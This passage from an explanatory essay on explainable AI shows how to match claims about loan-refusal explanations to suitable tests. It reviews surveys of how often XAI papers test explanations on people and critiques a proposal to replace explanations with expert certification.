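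| Faithfulness | The change named in each refusal letter would have led to approval | reruns of 500 refused applications with that change | any rerun ends in refusal |
| Completeness | The rule in our letters covers every applicant and matches almost all decisions | last month's decisions, and the rule "everyone is refused" | it omits anyone, matches under 99% of decisions, or does no better than "everyone is refused" |
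| Understandability | Refused applicants can use the letter to predict other decisions | refused applicants who read a letter without reasons | the gain is under 10 points |
| Satisfaction | Refused applicants like the new letter better | refused applicants who got the old letter | the average rating rises by less than half a point out of five |
| Appropriate reliance | The explanation helps loan officers catch wrong decisions | officers without the explanation | they overrule under 10 points more of the wrong decisions, or over 2 points more of the right ones |
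| Trustworthiness | Our approvals are sound for people with and without a payment history | the break-even rate of one default in six loans | either group defaults more often than that |
| Safety | We quickly correct refusals based on wrong records | an auditor's sample of complaints | we take over 14 days in more than 5% of cases |

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. In the invented figures for last year's loans, 55% of borrowers with no payment history defaulted, so the claim about trustworthiness would be false even if every letter were perfect. The lender could still truthfully advertise that applicants understand its letters.

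The claim no longer contains the word "so". To claim that its explanations make people trust it, the lender needs another experiment that measures trust with and without the explanations.

### Common substitutions

A reader who has to judge someone else's claim can look for the place where one goal has replaced another:

| Goal in the claim | What the test measured | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
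| Understandability | satisfaction | people rated the explanation, but nobody predicted a decision or looked for an error |
| Understandability for applicants | understandability for other readers | the readers in the test were students, engineers or language models |
| Faithfulness | plausibility | the right answer was whatever experts had marked as relevant, or the evidence is a few striking examples |
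| Completeness | additive completeness | the only evidence is that the contributions add up |
| Transparency | whether an explanation exists | there is no list of what the owner has disclosed and withheld |
| Trustworthiness | trust | there is a survey of users but no error rate for the system |
| Appropriate reliance | agreement with the system | there is no separate figure for the system's wrong decisions |
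| Safety | whether reviewers noticed a fault | nobody planted faults to find out whether the reviewers could detect them |

Naveed and colleagues write that the explanations in their fake-review experiment have advantages in understandability and decision support, but they measured both by asking people. A more exact claim would be that 166 people recruited online rated a language model's reasons as easier to understand than highlighted words, by 1.31 on a scale from −2 to +2. That claim helps someone choose a format without suggesting that people can predict which reviews the program will reject.

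### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the papers whose claims are backed by human tests. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a research database. A narrower search left 253 papers with terms suggesting that people had taken part. The researchers set aside 16 of these as off topic and found tests of the method on people in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 54% of the relevant papers but only 0.7% of the original 18,254.

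The 0.7% is probably much too low because the narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so the researchers could have missed papers whose abstracts used only those terms. They would have missed the fake-review experiment, whose abstract mentions an evaluation with 166 people but never uses the required combination of words.

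Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times as high, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people. But Nauta and colleagues found a much higher share. They examined 312 papers that had introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020:

| Evidence in the paper | Share of the 312 papers |
|---|---|
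| Only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples | 33% |
| Some quantitative evaluation | 58% |
| A user study | 22% |
| A user study with experts in the subject | about 5% |

If 22% of the papers that Suh and colleagues found had included a user study, about 4,000 would have done so instead of 128. The 22% rate may not apply to those papers, because Nauta and colleagues looked only at new methods from leading conferences up to 2020. Still, 22% is the better guide to how often researchers who propose a method test it on people, and 0.7% is best read as a lower limit.

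By either count, most papers lack a human test, but this is a fault only if they make a claim about people. Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability, which is right for understandability but wrong for faithfulness. Papers without human tests have other weaknesses. Nauta and colleagues found 73 papers that measured only one property, often whether the explanations fitted what people already believed, and warn against confusing this with correctness.

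The quality of the human tests is also a concern. Of the 128 papers with a human test, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many tests only asked people whether they thought something was explainable, or compared the new explanation with one that was obviously worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors. Neither survey counted how many papers used tests that matched their claims, which would be the most useful figure.

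### Whether to move beyond explainable AI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of 49 that includes Marzyeh Ghassemi, argue that the field needs replacing more than repairing and call for a shift to other kinds of research. Their criticism is limited to explanations added to a complex model afterwards to build users' trust. They do not object to models that people can read directly or to tools that help developers find faults.

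Their central argument is what they call the deep-superficial paradox. A deep explanation is faithful to a complex model but too complicated for most users, while a superficial one is easy to understand but inaccurate. They would rather have qualified experts test and certify a system's outputs. Like the philosopher Alex John London, they draw a comparison with drugs, but their example is acetaminophen (paracetamol) instead of aspirin. Research on how models work internally would continue, mainly for developers and scientists.

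Much of the evidence on trust and safety supports them, since no explanation can replace a count of defaults. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly thought a system doesn't need explanations if its mistakes have no serious consequences or if people have studied and validated it well enough in real use.

But a certificate would not give Mara what she needs. If experts certify that 95% of the lender's decisions are right, she still doesn't know whether hers is one of the wrong 5%, whether her bank recorded a payment wrongly, or what would get her a loan next time. EU law also entitles her to an explanation, even if experts have certified the system.

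The paradox is less serious than it looks, because it assumes that a faithful explanation must also be complete. A short explanation of a huge network has to leave out nearly everything, but what it includes can still be true. The clearest example is a counterfactual, which states how a different input would have changed the decision. Afroogh and colleagues overlook this partly because they define the field as one in which explanations come from a second, simpler model or from scores for the importance of each input. The faithfulness of such explanations is at best unknown.

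Afroogh and colleagues also leave out an important comparison group. As evidence that explanations can be counterproductive, they cite Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. But the biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations, so the experiment gives no reason to think the explanations did harm.

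Making narrower claims is therefore a better response to the field's failures than giving up on explanations for users. The lender can adopt the proposed expert testing for its claims about trustworthiness and safety, and still give explanations to applicants who need to understand or contest a decision. A claim that the system is "certified" would need the same six parts as a claim that it is "explainable". Otherwise the lender could get its system certified on borrowers with a payment history, then use the certificate to justify lending to people who have never borrowed.
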